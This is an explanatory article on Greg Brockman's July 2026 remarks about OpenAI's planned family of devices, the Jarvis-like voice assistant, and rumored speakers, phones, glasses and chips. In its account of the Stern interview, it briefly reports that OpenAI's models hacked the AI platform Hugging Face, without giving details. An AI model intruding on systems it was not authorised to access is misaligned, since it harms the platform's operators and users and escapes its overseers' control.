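# Greg Brockman's July 2026 interview on OpenAI's family of devices and personal assistant

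## Who is Greg Brockman, and how did OpenAI come to be making devices?

Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In a video interview that the technology journalist Joanna Stern published on 29 July 2026, he said that OpenAI was building "a family of devices". Six days earlier, at a briefing for journalists in New York, OpenAI had said it aimed to build a voice assistant like Jarvis, the AI butler in the Iron Man films. OpenAI's hardware plan goes back to 2023. Before the interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jony Ive, the designer who led the look of the iPhone at Apple, had done most of the talking about it.

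### Brockman's job

Brockman grew up in North Dakota, started at Harvard, moved to MIT and dropped out in 2010 to join Stripe, a young payments company, where he became chief technology officer. He described what came next in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026). When he wanted to leave Stripe in 2015, its co-founder Patrick Collison sent him to Altman for advice, half hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. Three minutes into the meeting, Altman asked what he wanted to do next, and they found that both had AI in mind. They founded OpenAI that year with several others, and Brockman became its chief technology officer.

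Brockman has been OpenAI's president since May 2022, but his work has changed a good deal. Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, described a new role that combined hands-on coding with company strategy, and said that Brockman was then busy training OpenAI's main AI systems. By late 2025 he was arranging the company's deals for data centers, chips and electricity, according to Fortune (2025), which called him OpenAI's "builder-in-chief".

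Brockman took over OpenAI's product organization temporarily in April 2026, when Fidji Simo, the executive who ran the company's applications, went on medical leave. The role became permanent in May. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*, he combined ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex, and the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, into one organization. He also kept his infrastructure work. Simo resigned on 9 July, twenty days before the Stern interview came out. CNBC then described Brockman as the "new second-in-command at OpenAI" and said there was no plan to hire a successor to Simo, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026). Finance chief Sarah Friar and strategy chief Jason Kwon took over some of Simo's duties.

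Brockman's role kept growing over the summer. Several senior people left in July and August, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. A source told Axios for *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that Brockman was "a founder in founder mode", meeting more customers and teams than before. The article also reports that he told journalists at a July roundtable that he had focused on computing power and models the year before, and was now focused on the "compute-powered economy".

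Brockman helps make the decisions he describes about what OpenAI will build, but he does not run the hardware work from day to day. OpenAI has a chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, and Ive leads the design. As OpenAI's president, Brockman also had good reason to make its plans sound large, because the company was preparing to sell its shares to the public in 2026.

### ChatGPT, agents and voice assistants

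Three kinds of software come up again and again in what Brockman, Altman and Ive have said.

ChatGPT began as a chatbot. A person types a request, and a language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text) writes a reply. For example, someone who lists the food in their fridge gets a recipe for dinner.

An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Its tools are other software, such as a web browser, a calendar or an email account. The model chooses a step, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step, until the job is finished or the agent has to ask its user something. Given the request "have four friends over on Friday", an agent could check the calendar, write the invitations and fill an online grocery basket.

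A voice assistant is software that answers aloud when people speak to it. A cook with flour on both hands, for example, can ask a kitchen speaker to set a ten-minute timer. Amazon's Alexa and the assistant in Google's Nest speakers have handled such requests for years. ChatGPT gained a voice in September 2023, at first for paying users of the mobile app. A GeekWire reporter found it imperfect, but at its best close to a scene from *Her*, the film about a man who falls in love with his computer's voice.

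A Jarvis would combine all of this. Its owner would talk to it as people talk to Alexa, about anything ChatGPT can discuss, and it would then do the work as an agent does.

### From a remark in 2023 to the purchase of io

In September 2023, the month ChatGPT gained a voice feature, news broke that Altman and Ive were discussing an AI device. Fortune (2023) asked a stock analyst about the report, and he thought AI would be at the center of new hardware designs, much as the personal computer had once been the future of consumer electronics.

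Altman gave his own reasoning in November of that year, at OpenAI's first conference for developers. The GeekWire reporter had asked whether ChatGPT's voice might come to smart speakers, and a follow-up question led Altman to discuss a device from OpenAI itself. He said that with a technology of this size, "there's supposed to be an amazing new computing device", but that OpenAI did not yet know what the device was and would make one only if there was "something amazing to do". His argument is thin. He relied on a past pattern, presumably the way the graphical screen came with the personal computer and the touchscreen with the smartphone, and gave no reason why AI should need a device of its own. He was much more definite about voice, which he felt confident would be a big part of how people use AI.

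The collaboration was further along than that answer suggests. Altman and Ive (2025) write in *A letter from Sam & Jony* that it began quietly about two years before May 2025, between OpenAI and Ive's design firm, LoveFrom. In December 2023, Gurman (2023) reported in *OpenAI calls in Apple's iPhone design boss* that Altman and Ive were recruiting Tang Tan, who led iPhone design at Apple. In 2024 Ive founded a company for the project, io, with Tan, Scott Cannon and Evans Hankey. Outsiders still knew so little a year after the first reports that Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman and Apple's legendary designer Jony Ive are collaborating*, could describe only an undisclosed project.

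Altman and Ive later told OpenAI's staff that they had originally planned for io to stay separate and to build and sell its own device using OpenAI's technology. According to AppleInsider (2025), they dropped that plan because they had come to see the device as a central part of using OpenAI rather than an accessory, and Altman concluded that the two companies had to combine. OpenAI announced on 21 May 2025 that it would buy io for about $6.5 billion, and the deal closed on 9 July.

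The purchase did not include Ive's own firm, LoveFrom, which remains independent but has what the letter calls "deep design and creative responsibilities across OpenAI". Around fifty people from io, plus three of its co-founders, became OpenAI employees. A year later they formed the core of a hardware group of more than 400, which works from io's old building in San Francisco's Jackson Square, across town from headquarters. LoveFrom, which has 50 to 60 staff, supplies the design, and Ive leads the project without being an OpenAI employee. Forlini and Herrera (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, describe this arrangement and see a risk in having several organizations with different habits shape the same products.

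OpenAI announced the purchase with a film and showed no product. In the film, Altman and Ive met over coffee and praised each other. Altman said he had taken a prototype home and lived with it, and called it the coolest piece of technology the world would ever have seen. Harry McCracken, writing in Fast Company Middle East (2025), thought this "runaway enthusiasm at best and Barnumesque puffery at worst". He was especially wary because Altman had been the biggest investor in Humane, whose AI Pin, a small assistant that clips onto clothing, had failed after much advance praise. McCracken concluded from that failure that expectations should stay low until there is something to sell.

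### One device or several?

On the day of the announcement, Altman and Ive also spoke to OpenAI's staff, and the Wall Street Journal obtained an account of the meeting. Much of what the public knows about the original idea comes from that account. Altman described an AI "companion" that would be aware of its owner's surroundings and could sit on a desk or fit in a pocket, but would be neither a phone nor a pair of glasses. He imagined it as a third device beside a laptop and a smartphone, and said he hoped to ship a first version by late 2026. The idea began with the thought that anyone who subscribed to ChatGPT should get a computer made for it. "We should just mail you new computers," Altman said. He and Ive then decided that existing kinds of computer would not do, because people had to type into a web page and wait.

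Altman told the staff that OpenAI would ship 100 million of these companions faster than any company had shipped that many of a new product. For comparison, McCracken recalled that Apple had forecast sales of 10 million iPhones in the first full year, a hard target at the time, and beat it.

In the same meeting, Altman said the collaboration would lead to a "family of devices", the phrase Brockman would use fourteen months later. Quartz and others repeated it from the Journal's report within days. The phrase was something of an aside, and AppleInsider noticed that Altman had spoken mostly of one device.

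In OpenAI's original public announcement, a letter quoted by Dezeen, Altman and Ive also explained that they had needed a new company to "develop, engineer and manufacture a new family of products". The version now on OpenAI's website is shorter and lacks those words. When the deal closed in July 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI and Jony Ive's startup seal the deal* again described the two companies as working on "a family of AI products for everyone".

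Jony Ive described the devices as a family in October 2025, when Altman interviewed him on stage at OpenAI's developer conference. Ive said the work had produced "15 to 20 really compelling product ideas" and that the difficulty was choosing among them. It would be easy if he knew that three of them were good, he said, and he added, "We're designing a family of products." *Legendary Apple designer Jony Ive wants to fix our relationship* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), a report on the event, credited him in its headline with up to 20 different gadgets. That overstates what he said, since he was counting ideas and went on to talk about being careful over which of them to pursue.

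He also gave a fuller reason for making new hardware than Altman had in 2023. According to VentureBeat, he argued that it would be absurd to have such remarkable technology "delivered to us through legacy products, products that are decades old". He saw a chance to relieve some of the overwhelm and despair people feel, and he wanted devices that would leave them "more peaceful, and less anxious". He called it an obscene understatement to say that people have an uncomfortable relationship with their technology, which was partly self-criticism, since he had helped design the iPhone. Neither he nor Altman offered any evidence that another device would improve matters.

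The two returned to the theme in November 2025, in an interview with Laurene Powell Jobs, the founder of Emerson Collective and widow of Apple's Steve Jobs. Altman compared using today's devices and apps to walking through Times Square, with lights flashing in his face and small indignities along the way. He said the new device would feel like a cabin by a lake in the mountains, where one could enjoy "the peace and calm". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*, reported that the device would gather context from its owner's life and use it to judge what to filter out and when to ask for a decision. Altman said the owner would trust it over time, and that it would have an "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life".

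The calm that Altman promised depends on the device collecting a lot of information about its owner, because it can stay quiet at the right moments only if it can detect what the owner is doing. A phone that interrupts everyone equally needs much less information.

Altman also said that the first prototypes were ready, that the device would be out in less than two years, and that others would follow. By the end of 2025, both of the men in charge had said publicly that OpenAI had more than one product in mind. On 22 July 2026, a week before Stern published her interview, Forlini and Herrera reported, citing a person familiar with the plans, that the design of the first device was final and that work on the wider family was continuing. Brockman's phrase was therefore not new when he used it, though neither Altman nor Ive had named any member of the family in these appearances.

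## What did Brockman say in July 2026?

Brockman talked about OpenAI's hardware twice in late July 2026, to a group of journalists in New York on July 23 and in the video that Joanna Stern published on July 29. He didn't name a product either time. In New York he spoke mostly about the voice assistant and where people might use it, while Stern asked him about the devices.

### The New York briefing

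OpenAI met the journalists on 23 July, the day it launched ChatGPT Voice in the ChatGPT desktop app. ChatGPT Voice uses the same technology as GPT-Live, a set of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time, which OpenAI had released on mobile devices earlier that month. The launch let programmers talk to Codex while they worked, and let anyone press a hotkey to give ChatGPT a spoken task from inside another application. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*, repeats OpenAI's example of someone planning a work trip who asks ChatGPT to check their calendar and inbox, then makes coffee while it does so.

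At the mobile launch, OpenAI told reporters on a press call that it had no hardware news, though Atty Eleti, who leads the ChatGPT Voice product, said voice could in time become "the primary interface to computing", according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). Brockman said a little more about hardware on July 23.

His remarks on voice are available in English in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI president Greg Brockman*, which calls the event a media roundtable. He said that "voice will be the interface of the future", and that this excited him because the computer would move closer to people, who would no longer have to contort themselves around it. He described clicking and typing as only a phase. "It was never what we wanted to be doing," he said, adding that nobody had done it a hundred years ago and that in a couple of years "no one's going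 to want to do it anymore". The historical claim is doubtful, since offices employed many typists in 1926. His forecast is also stronger than the one he gave Stern, when he expected the great majority of interaction to move to speech and admitted that he still prefers to type a quick message.

The technology site CNET reported Brockman's comments on the assistant and the hardware, and outlets in several countries retold its report. According to the fullest retelling, *OpenAI将打造"贾维斯"式语音助手，未来有望登陆第三方智能眼镜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Brockman said a voice assistant should be a single interface available on all of a person's devices. OpenAI would therefore want it to work with other companies' products as well as its own. Those products would connect through an API, and he described the one OpenAI might use as still at a very early stage.

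According to IT之家, he also told the journalists that OpenAI was developing its own hardware to solve a problem that it cared about a great deal and that others had long neglected. He thought the solution would represent the direction of AI as a whole, and that OpenAI had an angle other products might not cover. The site took this to mean that OpenAI might not follow the thinking behind today's wearable devices.

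Brockman did not name the neglected problem in the remarks that the site quotes, so the claim is hard to assess. He may have meant the interruptions and anxiety that Altman and Ive blame on phones, or the effort of bending over a keyboard, which he had just been complaining about. These problems would lead to different products. A device that replaces the keyboard mainly has to pick up speech well, while Altman's calm device also needs detailed information about its owner. Brockman also did not rule out a wearable, since a company can dislike the existing pins and glasses and still make something to wear.

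### Who mentioned Jarvis?

None of the retellings of CNET's report quotes Brockman using the name Jarvis. IT之家 describes a demonstration of the new voice interface, which it calls ChatGPT Live, and then writes that OpenAI, rather than Brockman specifically, brought up a larger goal, a voice assistant like Jarvis in *Iron Man*. Immediately afterwards, it reports Brockman as saying that the company was getting ready to move in that direction.

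Jin (2026), in the Russian article *Создатели ChatGPT готовят ответ Джарвису из «Железного человека»*, attributes the comparison to Brockman himself, writing that "according to him" OpenAI wants to create a voice assistant resembling Jarvis. But Jin cites CNET and The Indian Express and does not quote Brockman making the comparison. A third retelling, InternetUA's Ukrainian article *OpenAI хоче інтегрувати ChatGPT в розумні окуляри сторонніх розробників* (2026), covers the same meeting but does not mention Jarvis.

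The safest reading is that OpenAI presented a Jarvis-like assistant as its goal at the briefing and that Brockman endorsed the direction. It is unclear from the three retellings whether the name came from Brockman, a colleague, or CNET's reporter, who may have added it as a familiar comparison.

Brockman's own description was more technical. He said that Codex could already let agents operate an entire computer and would become far more capable. OpenAI had tied the voice interface to the Codex app, but he thought this was unnecessary and would make little sense to continue.

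Jin wrote that the assistant would carry out complex tasks "without human involvement", which is a stronger claim than any in the remarks that IT之家 quotes. When Brockman described a future agent to Stern, he imagined a person approving or rejecting its proposals over morning coffee.

### The Stern interview

Joanna Stern, who runs the outlet New Things, interviewed Brockman in a video called *OpenAI President On Reinventing Computers*, which lasts a little over 21 minutes. She previously wrote columns and made videos for the Wall Street Journal for twelve years, and before that helped start The Verge. According to her chapter list, as reproduced in Video Highlight's notes of the same title, the part on devices runs from 6:32 to 8:08, about a minute and a half. She and Brockman also discussed why ChatGPT's voice sounds so human, a demonstration of it on a desktop computer, Apple's lawsuit,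 the redesigned desktop app, a possible IPO, the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the public backlash against AI, and the privacy of ChatGPT's incognito mode.

Stern included in the interview the ChatGPT voice assistant she talks to in her car and on walks. She had told it to interrupt whenever Brockman used marketing language, but later said it had mostly failed to. Brockman used it for another purpose when the conversation turned to hardware.

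智东西's *OpenAI总裁放出狠话* (2026) reproduces the interview question by question in an edited Chinese translation. English-language reports, including T3's *OpenAI's first device could basically be a ChatGPT-powered Echo Show*, quote the most important phrases. In the table, words in quotation marks come from T3, and the rest paraphrases the translation.

| What Stern asked | How Brockman answered | What the answer commits OpenAI to |
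|---|---|---|
| What would a device for voice look like? | He said he was curious too, and passed the question to Stern's ChatGPT. | Nothing |
| What about the reports that OpenAI is making a smart speaker? | "We are building a family of devices." OpenAI was not ready to give details. | More than one device, which may or may not include a speaker |
| Does the first device need a screen? | He tried the chatbot again, then said "we'll just have to see". | Nothing |
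| Will the devices come out this year, in 2026? | "You should expect them soon." | A release before long, with no date or year |

Stern said that talking to a computer seemed to call for a new kind of device, and Brockman agreed that it felt that way. When she asked what the device would be, her chatbot answered in his place. It described an ambient device that would stay in the background and take little effort to use. Voice would be the main way to use it, but not the only one, and the device would give clear signals about privacy. Brockman said that sounded reasonable. Since he was responding to a chatbot's general description, his agreement is not evidence about OpenAI's designs.

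Her next question was harder to decline because it concerned a particular product. Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI's first device would be a home speaker that also serves as a conversation partner. The story spread widely. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) paired the speaker in its headline with Apple's accusation that OpenAI had stolen the idea. Brockman neither confirmed nor denied the report, but answered with the phrase that made the headlines.

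According to 智东西, Brockman said that OpenAI was not planning its investments around any single device, and that it thought about its own chips the same way. He said it wanted a complete range of devices that would keep providing value over time. It was asking what a device for the age of AI should be, and how to make one useful enough that people would keep using it at home and at work.

The remark about chips is the most informative part of the answer. Designing a chip has a large upfront cost that is easier to bear when several products use the chip, so a company that expected to sell only one device would have less reason to design its own. T3 interpreted Brockman similarly, as saying that OpenAI gets value from its chips by using them across a range of products.

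However, he did not say which chips he meant. OpenAI has announced one chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom for data centers. T3 notes that OpenAI has yet to show a chip for personal devices. Brockman could have meant a new chip inside a speaker, but he could equally have meant Jalapeño, since a small device can send its owner's speech to a data center and play back the reply.

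Describing a range of devices also makes the first one less important. In 2025 Altman promised OpenAI's staff that a single companion would sell in record numbers. If the first device disappoints, OpenAI can now describe it as the first of several. But Brockman did not say how many devices there would be or in what order they would appear, and he did not promise that all of them would go on sale.

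When the question of a screen came up, Brockman turned to the chatbot again, and Stern switched it off, complaining that he was using her own tool against her. He said "we'll just have to see," though OpenAI had probably already decided. Forlini and Herrera had reported a week earlier that the design of the first device was final, and if their source was right, OpenAI already knew whether it had a screen. Brockman added that he looked forward to releasing the devices but that this was not the moment to announce them.

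Finally, Stern asked whether the devices would arrive in 2026. Altman had told his staff in 2025 that he hoped to ship the first device by late 2026. Brockman said only that she should expect them soon, without giving a year. The Verge's *OpenAI president says it’s ‘building a family of devices’* quotes him as saying "you can expect them soon", while T3 has "should", which agrees with the Chinese translation. Stern then asked about Apple's lawsuit, which Brockman declined to discuss in detail.

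### How the press reported it

The reports of the interview contain much the same facts, and most of the writers noticed how little Brockman had disclosed, though the headlines were often bolder. The Verge stayed close to the conversation. It attributed the phrase to Brockman in its headline and pointed out in the article that he gave no release date and confirmed neither the speaker nor earlier rumors of a wearable.

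Several other headlines used the word "confirms". The News International's *OpenAI confirms to launch ChatGPT devices* (2026) reports that Brockman declined to confirm the speaker. According to the summary in Agarwal's *OpenAI president confirms a family of ChatGPT devices is coming soon* (2026), he gave no release dates or specifications, though a reader who saw only that headline would expect a launch announcement.

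The word "confirms" is accurate for one fact, that OpenAI is developing more than one device. This was already known, and Altman had repeated it to journalist Alex Kantrowitz on 18 December 2025, according to The Star's *Sam Altman hints at the radical design choices behind OpenAI’s upcoming devices* (2025). In July, Brockman added the connection with investment and chips, which few of the English reports mentioned.

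The Next Web's *OpenAI is building ‘a family of devices,’ Greg Brockman confirms* (2026) calls Brockman's reply about the speaker "a practised non-answer". Yet it also treats his phrase "a family of devices" as a sign that the speaker is only the first of a range, and it closes by stating that OpenAI has confirmed "the what and the why". Brockman had confirmed only that there would be more than one device. The claims about the speaker, and about a phone that the article describes as part of OpenAI's ambition, came from other people's reporting.

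Reports also differ slightly in how they quote Brockman. Gangwar (2026), in *Not just one*, says that Brockman gave no release timeline and would not say what form the devices might take. But the article quotes him as saying "coming soon", while The Verge and T3 both quote him as telling Stern to expect them soon. The difference in meaning is slight, though "coming soon" can suggest that there is already a product to sell.

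T3 speculated the most, and said it was guessing. Its headline mentions the Echo Show, Amazon's smart speaker with a screen. The article concedes that "we'll just have to see" is neither a confirmation nor a denial, but argues that "the emphasis on not being limited to voice" points to more than a microphone and a speaker. In the Chinese translation, only Stern's ChatGPT makes that point about the device. If T3 meant that remark, its case for a screen rests partly on a chatbot's opinion, with which Brockman had politely agreed.

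The New York briefing went through a similar process and was also translated. Brockman had said that OpenAI wanted its assistant on other companies' devices and that the API for this was at a very early stage. In Turkey, Sabah's *OpenAI’dan giyilebilir teknoloji hamlesi* (2026) announced in its headline that ChatGPT was coming to smart glasses. Jin's headline combined the answer to Jarvis with the wish to put the chatbot into glasses and gadgets from various makers, which makes a distant goal and an unfinished API look like a single plan.

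InternetUA called smart glasses one of the key directions for OpenAI's products. It also attributed to Brockman the view that an assistant in glasses needs access to their cameras, and that this approach is a matter of principle for the company. The quotations in IT之家 include nothing about cameras. The view is sensible, since an assistant that cannot see what its owner sees has less information, but it may have begun as a reporter's explanation. InternetUA credits its text to another website, so it is at least two steps removed from CNET.

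智东西 translated far more of the interview than the English reports quoted. Its headline was about Brockman's plan to remove the tabs from ChatGPT's desktop app rather than the devices.

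## Which devices could belong to the family?

Brockman named no products, so the candidates come from court papers, journalists' unnamed sources and an analyst who studies electronics suppliers. The evidence is by far the strongest for a portable speaker and close to hearsay for a pen.

OpenAI already sells one piece of hardware, a $230 keypad called the Codex Micro that programmers use to control Codex. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the keypad with the keyboard company Work Louder and that it reached customers in mid-July 2026. Brockman probably didn't have the keypad in mind when he spoke to Stern two weeks later, because it did not come from io and he told her about devices that people would keep using at home and at work.

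| Product | Best evidence for it | State of the evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Micro keypad | OpenAI sells it | On the market since July |
| Portable speaker | Unnamed sources at two news outlets, with matching details | Expected to be the first io device, but OpenAI has not shown it |
| Phone | One analyst's research into suppliers | Neither OpenAI nor the chipmakers have confirmed it |
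| Lamp | Unnamed sources | A prototype, with no release date |
| Glasses | Unnamed sources | A possible later product |
| Earbuds | Rumors under the code name Sweetpea | A possible later product |
| Pin or pendant | Unnamed sources | An idea that OpenAI has explored |
| Pen | Secondhand reports | Absent from the main lists of summer 2026 |

### The portable speaker

The speaker first came up in the autumn of 2025, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was working on one in addition to a pocket-sized device, according to UploadVR's *OpenAI Reportedly Considering Making ChatGPT Glasses*. The Information's *OpenAI Plans to Price Smart Speaker at $200 to $300* gave much more detail in February 2026, and Bloomberg added to it in July and August.

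9to5Mac's *OpenAI’s first device will be a portable speaker with a camera* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's July description of a "mobile, screen-free smart speaker" for the home. People inside OpenAI call it a computer built for AI that will make busy people more productive. It would control household appliances, play music, answer questions and respond to messages. By August, Bloomberg's sources were describing a metal doughnut the size of a hockey puck, about three inches across, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026).

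The camera would let ChatGPT see what the user is talking about. According to The Information, it could see objects on a nearby table, so a cook could put vegetables on the counter and ask for a recipe without listing them. The sources also described face recognition, similar to Apple's Face ID, for approving purchases. That feature is less certain than the camera, because the main retellings of Bloomberg's stories mention cameras and other sensors but not face recognition.

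Microphones might do more than those in an ordinary smart speaker, which waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" before acting on a request. In late 2025 the Financial Times described a palm-sized OpenAI device that would always be on and need no wake word, so its software would have to determine whether a person is talking to it or to someone else in the room. Datamation's *OpenAI's Secret AI Device Faces Pre-Launch Issues*, which summarizes that article, adds that the sensors would collect information continuously to build the assistant's "memory". Someone could then ask in the evening what a friend had recommended over breakfast.

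Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the speaker would also read its owner's emails and other personal information, and become more proactive over time. Combining this information with the camera's view would make the speaker more useful than either source alone. For instance, it might detect from an email that a flight is delayed, and from the camera that its owner is still at home packing.

A rechargeable battery would let the owner carry the speaker from the laundry room to the kitchen, and later to a bedroom to play music. Being able to move it matters more for a device with a camera than for an ordinary speaker, because people can shout a request from the next room but a camera can't see through the wall. Constant sensing uses power, so the battery will limit how long the speaker can work away from its charger.

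The speaker has no screen, so it needs other ways to show what it is doing. According to TechSpot, lights would come on when it listens and parts would move when it responds. The movement is also meant to make the device seem alive, according to Bloomberg's July story. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares it with ElliQ, a companion for older people that has been available since 2022. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp, has moving parts, and offers its owner jokes or questions several times a day.

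OpenAI has had trouble deciding how such a companion should talk. One insider in the Financial Times article called the assistant's personality a delicate balance, because it should be neither too flattering nor too blunt.

Leaving out the screen also has a practical drawback. A spoken answer works well for a timer or a song, but comparing six flights by ear is tedious, so the speaker would presumably have to send the options to a phone. If Bloomberg's sources are right, T3 was wrong to guess that the first device would resemble an Echo Show.

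The expected price has risen. The Information's sources gave a range of $200 to $300 in February, and MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) still gave that range in late July. Bloomberg reported $300 to $400 in August. The metal body and moving parts could explain the difference, but so could sources with different information. OpenAI has not announced a price.

It is also unclear whether this speaker is the pocket-sized companion that Altman promised his staff in May 2025. The companion was also meant to have no screen, according to MacRumors' *Details Leak About Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Set for 2026 Release* (2025). In autumn 2025, The Information treated the speaker and the pocket device as separate projects. But the palm-sized device that the Financial Times described was portable, could rest on a table, and had a camera, microphone and speaker, which closely matches later accounts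 of the doughnut.

The simplest explanation is that the two projects merged, or that the sources were describing one product all along. But the speaker Bloomberg described moves between the rooms of a home, while Altman wanted something people could take anywhere. If the projects are still separate, the companion may be another device in the family, one that OpenAI has kept better hidden.

### The phone

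Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, first reported an OpenAI phone in late April 2026. He wrote that OpenAI was developing smartphone processors with the chipmakers MediaTek and Qualcomm, according to Android Authority (2026). The Chinese manufacturer Luxshare would build the phone, and mass production would begin in 2028. Kuo based these details on his own supply-chain research.

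He believes OpenAI wants to make an "AI agent phone" that completes tasks for its owner instead of running separate apps, and that this requires control of both the operating system and the hardware. He also argued that only a phone captures everything about its owner's current situation, including location, activity and communication. A home speaker, for example, can't detect that its owner is in a meeting across town unless it gets that information from another device.

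Android Authority's *OpenAI might be fast-tracking its AI phone* (2026) reported on 5 May that Kuo now expected mass production in the first half of 2027, with MediaTek as the leading candidate to supply the processor. Qualcomm's shares had risen by as much as 13% on the first report, but within about a week it looked less likely to be a supplier. By July, MacRumors thought MediaTek would probably be the only one.

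The sales forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Kuo first projected 300 to 400 million phones a year, which Fortune (2026) placed in "iPhone territory". He later projected about 30 million for 2027 and 2028 combined, or about 15 million a year, around a twentieth of his earlier figure. The larger number may be for a much later stage, but it is very ambitious for a company that has never sold a phone.

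Other reports partly support Kuo's account. Bloomberg reported in July that OpenAI's long-term plans included a mobile AI device "capable of replacing the smartphone", though such a device need not be a phone. MacRumors also mentions that the camera-parts maker Sunny Optical has orders for two OpenAI devices. One could be the speaker, but the second at least shows that suppliers are preparing for another device.

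Other evidence makes a phone seem less likely. Altman told his staff in 2025 that the companion would not be a phone, although he was talking about the first device. Before Kuo published his report, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, discussed future AI hardware with Fortune and mentioned OpenAI and Meta. He talked about "things you wear", such as glasses, jewelry, pins and pendants. Fortune saw his comments as a reason to doubt the reports of a phone.

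In July, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had about five products in development, with the speaker first, and Brockman told Stern that the company was not planning its investments around any single device. So Wccftech, a hardware news site, seems to have been wrong to take Kuo's report to mean that OpenAI might have paused its other devices to focus on the phone.

### Glasses, earbuds and the rest

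The only sworn description of an OpenAI device comes from Tang Tan. The audio startup iyO, which makes custom-molded earpieces, sued OpenAI and io in 2025 because io's name resembled its own. Fortune (2025) reported that Tan told the court the prototype Altman had praised in the announcement film did not yet have a final design, "but it is not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device". Tan had a reason to stress the difference from iyO's products, but a false statement under oath would have been a serious risk for him and for OpenAI.

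His statement covers one prototype, not later products. 9to5Mac noted that it was carefully limited to immediate plans. Evans Hankey, another of io's founders, was just as precise, saying that io had "no current plans to offer a custom-molded earpiece product". Neither statement rules out ordinary earbuds, which come in standard sizes, or the doughnut-shaped speaker.

Rumors of earbuds code-named Sweetpea circulated in January 2026. TechSpot suggests that court filings later ruled them out, but Tan's declaration came about half a year before those rumors and described the first device. heise online's *OpenAI's AI gadget will arrive in 2027* mentions leaked details of a "special audio product" worn behind the ears, but treats them as unconfirmed. By late July, MacRumors listed earbuds only as a potential later product.

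Smart glasses have stayed on the lists longer, despite Altman's dislike of them. When reporters at the Sun Valley business conference in July 2025 asked whether his thick-framed sunglasses were smart glasses, he replied, "No, absolutely not, I don't like smart glasses." A few months later, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered making some, and in February 2026 it named them again as a possible part of the family. Tom's Guide's *Forget the HomePod* puts mass production no earlier than 2028.

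Altman's dislike is weak evidence about what OpenAI will sell years later, especially since he expressed it in an offhand reply. Brockman's remarks in New York are more relevant, because if OpenAI can put its assistant into other companies' glasses through an API, it has less need to make its own.

The lamp dates from The Information's February report, which again described it as a possibility. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) summarized that report slightly more strongly, describing the lamp as in development and the glasses as still under consideration. ChannelNews' *OpenAI Tipped To Launch AI Smart Speaker With Camera* reports that the lamp has reached the prototype stage. Its intended functions are unclear, but it may appeal to OpenAI because a lamp has a constant power supply and can hold a camera above a desk.

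The Information first reported on the pin in autumn 2025, along with a digital voice recorder. Bloomberg reported in July that OpenAI had explored a pendant, a version of the pin, and was interested in home robots. The later lists of devices omit the recorder.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s first AI gadgets could be coming soon* listed the pen in early 2026, based on earlier reporting by The Information. Wccftech describes a rumored device that people could carry in a pocket or around the neck, and that would turn handwritten notes into text and upload them to ChatGPT. Gangwar mentioned the pen on 30 July, but only as an earlier rumor about the first device.

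Tom's Guide listed five devices in early 2026: earbuds, a pin, a pen, glasses and a speaker. MacRumors also listed five in late July, but with a phone and a lamp instead of the pin and the pen. Some of the differences may reflect what leaked rather than what OpenAI decided. They are also consistent with Ive's account of a team choosing among 15 to 20 ideas. MacRumors warned that OpenAI could still cancel some of the later products. As of early December 2026, no fuller account had appeared since the July and August reports.

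### Which chips did Brockman mean?

The chips Brockman mentioned to Stern could go in a device or a data center, and the two kinds do very different jobs.

A chip inside a speaker or phone processes the signals from the microphones and camera, and can run small AI models on the device. This avoids the delay of sending data to a distant computer and waiting for a reply, and lets some functions work without an internet connection. A company that designs its own chip can include the circuits its models need and leave out others, which saves battery power. For example, a small circuit could monitor the microphone all day and wake the main processor only when somebody talks.

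According to Kuo's reports, the phone would use a customized version of MediaTek's Dimensity 9600, with two AI processors so that it could handle images and language at the same time. An improved image processor would help its camera cope with scenes that are partly bright and partly dark. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly developing its own smartphone chips with MediaTek and Qualcomm* adds that simple tasks could run on the phone itself. But a customized MediaTek processor would be only partly OpenAI's own.

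Jalapeño, the data-center chip that OpenAI (2026) announced in June, is for inference (running a finished model to answer people's requests), not for training new models. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to go from the first design to one ready for manufacture. They plan to install the chips in very large numbers, starting by the end of 2026.

OpenAI published test results in August in which its Jalapeño chip outperformed chips from Nvidia and others on several openly available models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected to run only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. OpenAI was well into developing a second version and had begun planning a third.

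Brockman probably meant Jalapeño and its successors. He took part in the June announcement, where he called the chip part of a "long-term full-stack infrastructure strategy", and a series of chips fits his point about not planning around a single product. Devices would also increase demand for the chips, since any question a speaker can't answer on its own needs inference. OpenAI argues in its announcement that popular products bring in the revenue to pay for the next generation of infrastructure.

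The other reading is still possible, because a speaker, a lamp and a pair of glasses could share one small processor. But that would mean Brockman revealed a new project in an answer where he refused even to confirm the speaker.

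## When will the first device arrive, and could Apple's lawsuit delay it?

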